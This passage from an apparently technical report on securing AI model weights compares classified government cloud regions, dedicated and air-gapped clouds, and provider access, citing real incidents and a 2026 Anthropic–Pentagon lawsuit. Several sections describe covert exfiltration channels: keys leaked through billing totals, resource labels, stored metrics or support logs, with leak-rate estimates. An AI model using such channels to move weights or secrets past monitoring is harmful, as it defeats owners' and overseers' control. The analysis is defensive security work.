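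An inward diode in front of a cluster would have stopped such an intruder from taking secrets out over that link, but not from wiping disks or shutting down servers. It would also have made the intrusion harder to investigate, because the diode would have blocked the cluster's logs from leaving too, and somebody would have had to go in to read them.

### Maintenance by people the customer did not know about

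A provider can also deliberately give access to the wrong people. In July 2025 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervised the work and were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage. Many of the escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience.

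An escort does much the same job as the guard in a cross-domain solution, but even a loyal escort who cannot read a script cannot tell whether it repairs the system or steals from it. ProPublica described this exposure but did not trace a particular theft to it.

The arrangement lasted about a decade, and Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice it, according to ProPublica. Microsoft has repeatedly said that it disclosed the practice to the government, but a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, does not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. That omission, in a plan submitted to one of the most powerful customers a cloud company can have, suggests that an AI developer should not treat a provider's security plan as a complete list of who can reach its machines.

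Soon after the story was published, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems", ProPublica reported. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other parts of the US government. It would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work.

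In September 2025 the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems. According to ProPublica, it also required vendors to keep a digital record of any maintenance by foreign engineers. An AI developer with a large enough contract could ask for a similar record covering all maintenance staff. The developer could then see who had worked on its servers, though the provider would still write the record.

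A one-way boundary would have made this kind of maintenance difficult, because a remote engineer could not see the error messages. Someone inside the boundary would have to read them and fix the fault, which means training and trusting more people on site.

### What stops when the management services fail

Amazon's accidental outage in October 2025 serves as a test of a server cut off from the systems that manage it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Late on October 19, one copy of a program that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses fell behind another. The slower copy overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region with no addresses, so programs could not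 open new connections to it.

The failure spread to EC2 through a system that manages the physical servers. This system holds a "lease" on each server and renews it with a state check every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so they began to fail at once and the leases gradually ran out. Servers already running customers' programs carried on normally. But Amazon could not start or stop anything on a server whose lease had run out, or offer that server to a new customer.

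Engineers restored the database's addresses in under three hours. The management system then tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out before finishing, and Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this. All the leases were renewed by 5:28 a.m., so some servers may have gone more than five hours without a completed check. Launches returned fully to normal at 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the trouble began.

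The outage supports Capital One's point that servers can keep running without the EC2 control plane, at least for some hours. The state check needs a reply, so servers behind an inward diode would lose their leases and remain in the same condition as during the outage for as long as the diode was in place, unless Amazon redesigned the system.

A long training run could not keep going through such an outage without replacement servers. At the failure rate Meta saw with Llama 3.1, a cluster of 16,000 chips would be interrupted four or five times in 14 hours. The tenant would need spare servers already running inside the boundary and its own scheduler to bring them into the run. It would also need its own source of credentials. During the outage, credentials expired on some machines running Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines but could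 not launch new ones, which left customers' clusters unusable. Amazon finished repairing them more than a day after the outage began.

Customers could do little during the outage, and for part of the night some could not log in to Amazon's console or open a support case. The outage also affected Outposts, the servers that Amazon installs in customers' own buildings. AWS lists their "lifecycle operations", which would include starting and replacing them, among the functions that failed. Moving hardware to the tenant's site does not by itself stop it from depending on a distant control plane.

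### Why the absence of reported thefts proves little

None of the published accounts of these incidents mentions stolen AI model weights. But they cover only a handful of cases, most of them at Microsoft, so such a theft may have been reported elsewhere. Even if no report existed anywhere, that would be weak evidence that no theft had happened.

The victim may not notice a breach. An attacker who used the Entra flaw only to read data would have left the customer no log, and one who logs in with a stolen credential looks like a member of staff. Copying the weights also leaves the originals in place, and a thief who then runs the model privately gives the developer no further clue.

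Even a victim that notices a breach may not disclose it. The Air Force would not comment on the Cloud One breach, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources. The public learned of Microsoft's advisory on API Management through a Reddit post. A developer whose weights were stolen would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government investigating the theft might ask it to.

Providers are more open about failures that customers notice. AWS promises a public summary when a problem with broad impact makes a large share of control plane requests fail, affects much of a service's infrastructure, or cuts power or the network. A theft that disrupted no service would not meet those criteria, although a contract or a data-breach law might still require Amazon to tell the customer.

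The lack of reported thefts is evidence against some kinds of theft. A thief who published a leading model's weights, or sold them widely, would probably be found out, because other people could run the model and recognize its answers. An intelligence service has no reason to publish or sell the weights, so its theft could go unnoticed.

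## Deployed systems: classified government cloud regions

Amazon and Microsoft already run classified regions, which are separate copies of their clouds, isolated from the public internet, where US government agencies keep secret information. Amazon says it launched its first cloud infrastructure for government in 2011, began classified work in 2014 and was accredited for every level of US classification in 2017. An AI developer that wants a provider to work inside a boundary is therefore asking for something that at least one hyperscaler has done for government customers for over a decade.

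The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, sets the rules a provider must meet to host defense data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts that data into impact levels. Level 2 covers public or nearly public information, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Other policies govern information classified above Secret.

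### A second cloud inside the fence

At level 6, the provider must build a closed environment with its own processing, storage and management systems, dedicated to government customers and separate from the rest of its cloud. DISA still expects this environment to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. The provider therefore installs a second control plane that manages only the machines in the closed environment.

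Under these rules, a request for a server would go roughly as follows:

1. An engineer at a government agency works at a terminal on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. The engineer logs in to the region's ordering page with a credential from the government's own identity system for Secret networks.
2. The request travels over SIPRNet and through a gateway into the region.
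3. The region's control plane finds a machine and starts it.
4. Monitoring data goes to management systems that are also on a Secret network.
5. If the machine fails, a cleared employee of the provider logs in with a SIPRNet token, a physical device that proves the employee's identity, or goes into the secured building to repair it.

None of these steps needs the provider's commercial control plane. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a working example, Azure Government Secret. It has three regions more than 500 miles apart and connects directly to SIPRNet, and cleared US citizens operate it. Microsoft built it on the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud.

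For an AI developer, the most important difference is between levels 5 and 6, because level 5 still resembles an ordinary cloud. The table compares DISA's rules at these two levels for a commercial provider working from its own buildings.

| | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Physically separate from customers outside the federal government | The same, on infrastructure dedicated to classified work |
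| Provider's management network | May connect to the company's corporate network and the internet, and may extend worldwide | Dedicated to Secret work |
| Provider's staff with access | US citizens, nationals or other US persons | US citizens, with at least a Secret clearance |
| Administrator login | Hardware token | SIPRNet token |
| Users' connection | Private link to the Defense Department's unclassified network; the provider's cloud may also be on the internet | SIPRNet or another approved circuit for classified data |

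Encryption keeps the circuits to a level 6 region private. Within government sites, the traffic runs over government equipment. Outside them, commercial carriers may transport it, but it is encrypted with algorithms approved for national security use, so anyone who tapped the carrier's fiber would get only unreadable data.

A region like this is closed but not one-way, because data flows in both directions between it and SIPRNet. SIPRNet has approved gateways to the internet for certain users, such as officials with special travel equipment. DISA requires an access point between SIPRNet and the region, with a firewall that lets SIPRNet users open connections to the cloud and receive replies. The firewall blocks connections opened from the cloud, apart from approved exceptions.

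This is one-way initiation, the same principle Amazon uses on its Nitro Cards. DISA aims to protect the defense network from a compromised cloud. The firewall would also obstruct a malicious program that tried to send weights out of the region by itself, but not one that replied to requests from an accomplice on SIPRNet.

### How software gets in

A classified region that closely copies a commercial cloud needs a steady supply of new software, most of which the provider's engineers write outside the region. For years, bringing it in often meant burning files onto CDs and carrying them across by hand, according to Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*.

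Amazon built the AWS Diode service for such transfers. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes it as a cross-domain solution that runs entirely within Amazon's infrastructure. A customer places a file in S3, Amazon's storage service, and uses a programming interface to control the transfer to a cloud in another security domain. Amazon writes that the service has an approved security plan and passed an assessment by a joint test team.

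The description dates from December 2020, and Amazon now marks it as historical and possibly outdated. At that time the service controlled data flowing toward classified regions, the same direction as an inward diode. Commercial companies could use it only to supply data or services to the US government, so an AI developer could not have rented it to guard its own training cluster. The description does not state whether a physical diode enforced the direction, and the service's name alone is not enough to establish that.

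A newer route opened in June 2025, when DISA received approval to use an Amazon cross-domain solution in Citadel. Citadel is a software factory, a shared set of tools that government teams use to write, test and release programs. The cross-domain solution moves data between Citadel's unclassified part, at level 5, and its classified part, at level 6. A team can now write a program on the unclassified side and transfer it to the classified side without using a disk.

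The government has a power over the provider's own updates that an ordinary tenant lacks. DISA requires 30 days' notice before a significant change to a cloud service, and it can withdraw the service's authorization if the provider makes a risky change without approval. An AI developer could ask for the same terms in a contract.

The notice helps only if somebody examines the change. DISA's assessment excludes any software needed to operate or configure the cloud service. That software goes through the normal software approval process instead, so a level 6 authorization does not by itself show that anyone outside the company has read the control plane's code. An attacker who corrupted an update at the provider could still get it across the boundary as legitimate software, though the corrupted software would then need a way to send anything back.

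### What comes out again

Classified regions produce the same operational records as other clouds. Under DISA's rules on data ownership, the provider owns the customer usage logs it needs for billing, the data it uses to plan capacity, and the monitoring data on service health and attacks. It must share some or all of these records with the customer, for purposes that include checking the bill, and the contract sets the details.

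Those ownership rules do not specify how usage records reach a billing department outside the fence, or name anyone who must inspect them on the way. Amazon's account of AWS Diode covers only the inward direction. Mohseni describes the Citadel service as moving data "between" the two levels, without explaining how anyone reviews files that leave the classified side. These sources therefore leave open how outbound data is inspected, which matters most to a developer guarding weights.

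The provider might not need to send much billing data out of the region. A cleared employee could add up the month's charges inside the region and carry out a single figure. This would protect the weights themselves very well, but not an encryption key. If the figure had 64 bits and a malicious program controlled all of them, a terabyte of weights would take about 10 billion years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take four months.

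Fault reports need more detail than bills do. DISA requires customers' management and monitoring traffic at level 6 to use SIPRNet, and it requires the provider to manage the region from a Secret network. A fault report can therefore reach cleared staff without leaving classified networks. If those staff can't solve the problem, they may need help from the engineers who wrote the software, many of whom probably lack clearances. One option is to reproduce the fault on unclassified equipment, as Amazon does with rare faults on Nitro servers. Another is to write a description that omits anything secret, but this requires a reviewer who understands what the description could reveal.

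Data can also leave on discarded equipment, and the rules for this are stricter. A provider on Defense Department premises may not reuse or dispose of level 6 storage hardware at a lower classification. The provider must make the data on that hardware irretrievable, following a National Security Agency (NSA) manual on declassifying storage devices. A commercial tenant should want an equivalent rule.

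### More regions, and a wider set of customers

Amazon opened Secret-West, its second region for Secret information, on October 22, 2025. According to AWS (2025), the region brings computing closer to users in the western United States and lets agencies spread their work over two distant sites. A customer can then keep working if one region fails, without sending classified data to a commercial region.

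In 2026 Amazon extended this infrastructure to contractors with AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Konkel (2026) reported the launch on June 30 in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. According to MeriTalk, the service gives companies their own tenancy within Amazon's Secret region. It is open to defense contractors, research institutions and other members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for clearing private organizations to handle classified information. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it. Amazon describes the service as the first to give contractors classified cloud access for workloads they own.

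On the same day, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud built with Amazon. It holds Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud with an enterprise authorization for such data. The agency plans to use it to connect its laboratories and factories, run simulations, and support the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. The agency evidently considers the boundary strong, since it is willing to put weapons design data in a hyperscaler's cloud, but it also has legal and physical powers over that cloud that a company lacks.

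CoreWeave took a different approach in July 2026, when it announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). CoreWeave will put its AI platform in sealed facilities accredited for intelligence work, and Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations. This separates the cloud company's role from the security role, which could also suit an AI developer, provided the security company does not simply follow the cloud company's instructions.

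Japan's government also wants an isolated cloud. *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Oracle had moved ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the competition to build it. The United States had pressed Japan to strengthen its defenses against Chinese hacking before the two countries share more secrets. As of July, the government had not decided and could still divide the work among several companies.

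### Running models and training them

Secret regions can run frontier models. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who use it takes much longer.

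This evidence concerns finished models. The developer trains the model elsewhere and sends a copy of the weights across the boundary. The boundary then helps protect that copy, but not the original, which stays wherever the developer trained the model or now serves its other customers. A thief who wanted Claude's weights could look for a less protected copy outside the classified network.

Training a frontier model inside a classified region would need far more equipment. The NNSA's announcement mentions AI and advanced computing but gives no number of accelerators and does not report any training of frontier models. Amazon offered contractors up to $20 million in credits to help them move classified work to its cloud, and set up a $1 billion credit program for intelligence agencies. Credits are discounts, so they don't show the price of a classified server or the agencies' total spending.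 They are still small by the standards of frontier AI, since the whole $1 billion would not cover one month of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX at the full rate.

Delays are easier to document than prices. The NSA takes at least three months to evaluate a provider's key management service for defense use. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Such delays would be hard for a developer that releases a new model every few months, although it would not have to repeat the clearance for each model.

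### The Anthropic case: who can reach a model inside the fence

A legal dispute in 2026 produced unusually direct evidence about what a model's supplier can do once the model is on a classified network. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

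In a filing in the California case, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could try to disable the technology or change the model's behavior "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations." Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said at a hearing that the company might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

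Anthropic answered that it could not do this after delivery. In April it told the appeals court that it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also argued that the law was meant for deliberate sabotage by hostile actors, and that the government had not properly considered milder measures such as operational controls.

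The California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's risk assessment had relied on Anthropic having a back door into the deployed model, and that the government had since retreated from this claim. The judge wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access." The government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

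The order also describes what happens to outgoing data. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitoring feature that gives users' prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the feature cannot intervene in what the model does. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Defense Department uses Claude Gov. Its usage policy there is only a contract, which it has no technical means to enforce.

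The finding rests on what the two sides left undisputed, and no engineer inspected the network for the court. That is still fairly strong evidence, because the government ran the systems and had a strong reason to prove that a back door existed, but conceded the point.

On September 25, the appeals court reached the opposite result on the second designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, Judge Henderson, a member of the panel, saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company. In October, Anthropic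 asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

The two rulings applied different laws, and their statements about the technology can both be true. A supplier that cannot reach a model on a classified network can still determine how it will behave there, because training shapes the weights before delivery. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will keep refusing them without any connection to the supplier. The customer can test for such behavior before deployment but may not find all of it. Each new version brought into the network raises the same problem.

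The case shows that a company can supply a frontier model and then receive no telemetry from it. The boundary keeps out the owner of the weights, who might otherwise have monitored them. If someone inside the boundary copied Claude Gov's weights, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the government or the companies hosting the model to notice and tell it.

### Whose boundary it is

The litigation concerned Anthropic's access, not that of the cloud companies that host Claude Gov, whose employees work inside the boundary. DISA acknowledges that a provider's staff are usually not approved to see customers' information but "can potentially gain access to the information through their duties." Background checks, citizenship rules and audits of every management action make misuse less likely, but a clearance does not stop an employee from copying a file.

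DISA's technical remedy is encryption with keys that only the customer controls. It expects this for stored data at every impact level. The customer can keep the keys in its own hardware or use a provider's key service that the NSA has evaluated and approved. As in a commercial cloud, this encryption does not protect weights while they are in use, and a technician with the right tools may have physical access to the machine.

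A classified region gives much better protection against outsiders. Someone with a stolen password would also need a SIPRNet token and a way onto the network. An intruder in the provider's commercial control plane could not send commands to the region directly, and would have to corrupt an update and wait for someone to bring it in. Because the management network is isolated, the kind of escorted maintenance from China that ProPublica exposed would also be much harder. At level 6, everyone with access to the systems must be a US citizen. Cleaners and other workers who have no electronic access and lack the required background check may enter with an escort.

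A government region protects weights better against foreign states than against the US government. Foreign intelligence services would have to get past cleared staff and guarded buildings, while the US government is the region's customer, accredits it and grants the clearances. According to the California court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during the dispute over Claude that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without restrictions. Moving weights into a government region would not protect a developer from that kind of pressure.

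Most AI developers could not move their model weights into a classified cloud region. Only providers under contract to a federal agency may offer level 6 services, and DISA requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. Contractors can use such a region to run Secret systems for the Defense Department and, with approval, to store and process other Secret defense information. Amazon's service for industry widens this access, and an AI developer with a facility clearance might qualify for it. But the weights of a commercial model are not normally classified, and neither DISA's rules nor Amazon's announcements describe these regions as a place for a company to protect its own trade secrets.

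The isolation also depends on the customer's power to impose it on the provider. DISA can refuse to authorize a service, require separate equipment and staff, and later withdraw its approval. Even those powers did not prevent the escorted maintenance of other defense systems. An AI developer that wanted the same separation could enforce it only through its contract and spending, and would have to hire its own inspectors.

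## Deployed systems: dedicated hardware, disconnected clouds and self-run clusters

A classified region has its own control plane because the US government can refuse to use anything less. An AI developer has to manage its own machines or choose from what companies sell: a whole cluster reserved in a provider's data center, the provider's racks installed in the developer's own building, or a cloud that runs without any connection to the provider. These four arrangements differ mainly in who runs the control plane, which largely determines whether a diode would be practical.

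### A cluster reserved for one tenant

The largest rented clusters already serve a single customer. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, which it had built for Anthropic, was running with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1. Exclusive use keeps other customers off the processors and the internal network, which rules out attacks that depend on sharing them.

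The provider still runs the control plane, and a cluster this size needs a lot of management. If 500,000 chips failed as often as the ones Meta used to train Llama 3.1, a fault would interrupt the work about every six minutes. The provider's staff need a report of each fault to know which machine to repair. Even if a tenant got a diode into the building plans, the provider would have to rewrite its management software to work without replies.

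### Outposts: Amazon's racks in the customer's building

AWS Outposts are racks of servers that Amazon installs in a customer's building and continues to manage. Each Outpost belongs to one of Amazon's regular cloud regions, its parent Region, and depends on a connection to it called the service link, which AWS's *Connectivity through service link* describes as "necessary". The customer can run the link over the internet or a private line.

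According to AWS's *Anchor connectivity*, the Outpost's servers open the link by making outbound encrypted connections to fixed points in the parent Region. The customer can therefore set its firewall to block every connection that starts from the internet, as AWS's *Firewalls and the service link* explains. Again, only the initiation is one-way, since Amazon's commands come in and reports go out once the link is up.

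Customer data, management commands, monitoring data, and firmware and software updates all share this link. AWS applies the updates automatically. Even if a customer keeps all its own data on the Outpost, the Region still receives server identifiers, monitoring measurements, metering records, and the names and labels of resources. A program with permission to name or label resources could write a short message in those fields, such as part of an encryption key.

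Backups are a bigger risk to weights. By default, AWS stores snapshots of an Outpost's network disks in the parent Region, so a routine backup could copy the weights out of the building unless the developer changed this setting. Some first-generation racks can keep snapshots on site, and the customer can set a policy that blocks copies elsewhere.

#### When the link is cut

AWS documents what happens to an Outpost that loses its service link:

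- Servers that are already running continue to work, and people on site can still reach them.
- Nobody can launch, start, stop or terminate a server.
- Network disks keep working, but if the underlying storage hardware fails, the system cannot restore the lost redundancy. The risk of losing data grows the longer the link is down.
- The Outpost stores measurements and logs for up to seven days and sends them when the link returns. After seven days, some may be lost.
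- Servers that use only local disks can recover from a power failure without the Region, according to AWS's *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store* (2024). Servers that boot from network disks cannot.

An inward diode on the service link would leave an Outpost permanently disconnected, because an encrypted connection needs replies. A developer could cut the link for a short job and accept the risk of a fault. But a malicious program could put a message in the stored measurements, and the Outpost would send it to Amazon when it reconnected. AWS says that Outposts racks are not designed for disconnected use and refers customers who need that to other products, such as EKS Anywhere.

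#### What the customer gains by holding the cable

In a provider's data center, the provider's equipment enforces any cap on outgoing traffic. An Outpost's traffic passes through the customer's own router, which Amazon's control plane cannot reconfigure, so the customer can enforce a cap that would survive a break-in at the provider.

The difficulty is setting the limit low enough. AWS requires a link of at least 500 megabits a second for each compute rack, and a link that fast could carry out a terabyte in about four and a half hours. If the router let out only 10,000 bits a second, moving the same terabyte would take about 25 years, or 19 months if the data were compressed 16-fold. Nothing in Amazon's documentation suggests that an Outpost would work properly over such a slow link. Amazon encrypts the traffic, so the customer can't inspect it and the router can only count bytes.

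The customer is responsible for the physical security of the racks and can watch Amazon's technicians, who schedule a visit when hardware needs maintenance. Each rack has a removable security key that protects the stored data. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable, so the customer can return the hardware without returning readable weights.

An Outpost is too small for frontier training. Each of its compute racks draws roughly 10 to 30 kilowatts, whereas one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack needs about 120 kilowatts.

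### AI Factories: a private region with a parent

Amazon sells a larger product, AWS AI Factories, to customers who have space and power for an AI cluster in their own data center. Amazon says they "operate like a private AWS Region", and AWS (2025) promises "complete separation and operating independence". A buyer could easily conclude that the dedicated hardware comes with a dedicated control plane, as it does in a classified region.

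An AWS AI Factory is private in the sense that nobody else uses the machines, but the customer's commands still go through a Region that other customers share. According to AWS's answers to customers' questions, engineers use an AI Factory through the standard console and programming interfaces of its parent Region, where it appears beside the other Availability Zones, the groups of data centers that make up a Region. Amazon's global network connects the AI Factory to its parent Region, and only Amazon's staff may operate the infrastructure.

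The promised separation mainly covers the customer's data. Training jobs, prompts and answers stay inside the AI Factory unless the customer connects it to a service in the Region, such as S3 storage. This helps a customer whose regulator wants data kept in the country. The Region's control plane can still manage the servers, and AWS applies the same monitoring and management there as in its Regions.

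AWS does not describe what an AI Factory can do when disconnected from the Region. Requests to launch or stop servers go through the Region's interfaces, so they would presumably fail, as they do on an Outpost. A developer considering one should ask AWS for a list like the one for Outposts, and test it before moving any weights in.

A large customer can still negotiate useful restrictions. AWS offers to limit local staff by nationality or security clearance, and to set up programs that monitor and audit access to data. These measures reduce the risk from a provider insider at the site, but would do less against an intruder in the Region's control plane. Amazon describes the network's scale only as "thousands of accelerators", and estimates that installation takes three to six months once the building is ready.

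How isolated such hardware is depends partly on its parent region. Amazon has announced plans to let customers connect Outposts to its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which has separate control systems. An Outpost connected there would still send reports to a part of Amazon, though a different one.

### Clouds that run without the provider

Google and Microsoft sell clouds whose control plane runs on the customer's site. Of the two versions of Google Distributed Cloud, only the air-gapped one works without a connection to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes a system "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Microsoft's equivalent is an option for Azure Local, its software for running Azure services on a customer's hardware.

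Microsoft's version shows how little a control plane needs from outside. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* describes the installation, which together with Microsoft's other guides gives this sequence:

1. The customer signs in to the ordinary Azure website, creates a record for the new system and states how many processor cores it will manage.
2. The customer downloads a manifest of less than a kilobyte, which contains licensing information, and more than 250 gigabytes of software.
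3. Someone takes the files to the site, for instance on a portable disk.
4. Staff there install a virtual appliance, a ready-made virtual machine that acts as the control plane. It gives them a local version of the Azure website, where they create servers, grant permissions and manage keys.
5. Updates enter the same way. Microsoft issues a package every month.
6. If Microsoft's help is needed with a fault, staff collect logs and take them out.

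Microsoft says the appliance needed at least 64 gigabytes of memory in the preview release. The control plane of a small cloud can therefore run in one virtual machine on an ordinary server. This control plane offers fewer services than public Azure.

A developer guarding weights has to choose the right option when ordering, because Microsoft also offers "limited connectivity". Under that option, the servers' traffic stays on the local network, but the control plane appliance may connect to Azure for support and updates, which would give the weights another way out.

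#### Updates

Google's customers also bring in software by hand. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, they download it on a connected machine, copy it to a portable drive, upload it at the isolated site and compare its checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents, with the expected one. Google accepts MD5 and SHA256 checksums. SHA256 is the safer choice, because researchers have long been able to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

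A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one Google issued. As in a classified region, a program corrupted before release could still get in, but it would then need a way to send the weights out.

The portable drive could carry the weights out, because a disk big enough for the update can also hold a compressed copy of them. The developer could forbid drives from leaving the site once they arrive, or replace them with an inward diode. At ten gigabits a second, Microsoft's 250 gigabytes would cross a diode in less than four minutes. The local control plane does not need to send a reply, so a diode suits this design much better than it suits an Outpost.

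#### Faults

Staff can do most troubleshooting on site. Google's monitoring and logging run on the isolated system, where staff can search the records and set alerts. Microsoft provides tools for collecting logs, including a fallback for when the normal method fails.

Fixing harder faults may require the engineers who wrote the software. Microsoft warns customers who choose the air-gapped option that they will have to move data, such as support logs, in both directions when required. An air gap is not strictly one-way in practice, because people carry files out across it.

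A developer needs rules for these files. Several gigabytes of logs could hide a heavily compressed model, and a reviewer cannot read that much text. Sending out only a short extract that a person has checked, or typing a description of the fault on a connected computer, would be safer but would make repairs take longer.

#### Bills

Ordinary Azure Local had long needed a constant connection to Azure, "for billing purposes if no other reason", as the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) put it. Billing needs very little data. Microsoft's *Azure Local pricing* bases the charge on the number of physical processor cores in the system and the number of days it stays registered. A program cannot change the core count by using the processor more heavily.

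This property lets the disconnected version do without a live meter. The customer states the number of cores when ordering, commits to a year and pays monthly. Microsoft states that the installation itself sends no metadata to the Azure region that handles billing. This arrangement is a practical example of Lampson's masking. Microsoft must trust the customer's count or check it some other way, such as by inspection.

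Google charges for the air-gapped version by services consumed and capacity used, so the system needs a meter, which can stay on site. Customers view their usage on dashboards in the local console. Someone must then tell Google or its partner what the customer owes.

Even a monthly total could leak a key if it were detailed enough. Google Cloud lists six separate charges for monitoring and logging, including one for each million measurements stored and one for each gigabyte of logs searched. A malicious program could raise or lower some of these charges. If it controlled 20 bits of each of the six figures, it could leak a 256-bit key in three monthly bills. The developer could prevent the leak by negotiating a flat fee, or make it much slower by rounding the totals before they leave.

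#### Who operates them, and at what size

The tenant does not always run a local control plane. Microsoft's customers operate their own systems, whereas Google's product is a managed service. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* states that Google or a trusted partner can run it. If Google's employees run it, the air gap keeps out an intruder in Google's public cloud, but provider insiders are still within the boundary.

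Both products have conditions that would be awkward for an AI developer. Google supplies the hardware and software together. Production systems start at four racks, and an evaluation system costs at least $300,000 a month. Microsoft must approve each customer's reason for working disconnected. In July, Directions on Microsoft (2026) called the requirements burdensome and recommended the option only to organizations already committed to Azure Local.

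Google's racks can include graphics processors and run Google's own AI models. Neither company's documentation gives a maximum number of accelerators or describes training a frontier model on a disconnected system. Google builds these racks from industry-standard equipment instead of the custom infrastructure in its own data centers, so its experience of training Gemini in those data centers does not apply directly.

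### A local operator between the hyperscaler and the customer

Some European governments and companies want to use an American cloud's software without giving an American company control of their data. Google offers them Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate copy of its cloud that an independent local company operates. In France that company is S3NS, a joint venture between Google and Thales, a French defense and technology group.

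S3NS employs nearly 200 people and runs the data centers, while Google supplies the software. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how an update gets in:

1. Google releases an update, and S3NS intercepts it.
2. The update goes to a quarantine environment, a second cloud with no customer data in it.
3. Automated tools open each binary, a program in the form a machine runs, and check it against security criteria.
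4. S3NS runs the new version and compares its behavior with that of the old one.
5. Staff decide whether to install it in the cloud that customers use.

Tenants have no such control over Amazon's Nitro firmware. S3NS also has access to Google's source code, which puts it in a much stronger position than the digital escorts in Microsoft's defense work.

S3NS receives about five million updated components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. People cannot read that much code, so the protection depends on what the automated tests check. Comparing versions would catch a program that started contacting a new address. It could miss one that behaved normally until it found a set of model weights, because the quarantine environment contains no customer data. This account also comes from the technical director of S3NS, who has an interest in presenting the process well.

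S3NS has had some outside checking. On December 17, 2025, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, granted it the SecNumCloud qualification, which covers how the cloud is built, who administers it and which law applies. ANSSI requires an audit every year and a full review every three years.

Reports can also go back to Google. According to Google Cloud, a system called the Boundary Proxy controls communication between Google and the separate cloud, and the local partner must approve what enters and leaves. The proxy therefore works like a guard in a cross-domain solution, not like a diode. Billing does not need this connection, because the partner's own cloud produces the bills and Google's console does not show customers' usage.

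#### Amazon's European cloud

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has the same owner as its global cloud but separate control systems. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the sovereign cloud opened, describes independent billing, account and identity systems, all running on equipment in the European Union. Accounts from the global cloud do not work there. An intruder who took over the global identity system would therefore not automatically get in, much as dirkjanm expected Microsoft's national clouds to resist the Entra flaw.

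Customers' data and the labels and permissions they create stay in the EU unless the customers decide otherwise, but some of Amazon's operational data, such as internal system metrics, may leave. Amazon's global teams use this operational data for capacity planning, performance monitoring and security. They also continue to write the software.

Amazon also says the European cloud could keep running indefinitely if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. If so, it can run without sending those metrics out. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask Amazon to stop sending them, or to send only averages.

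#### Why legal separation is not one-way transfer

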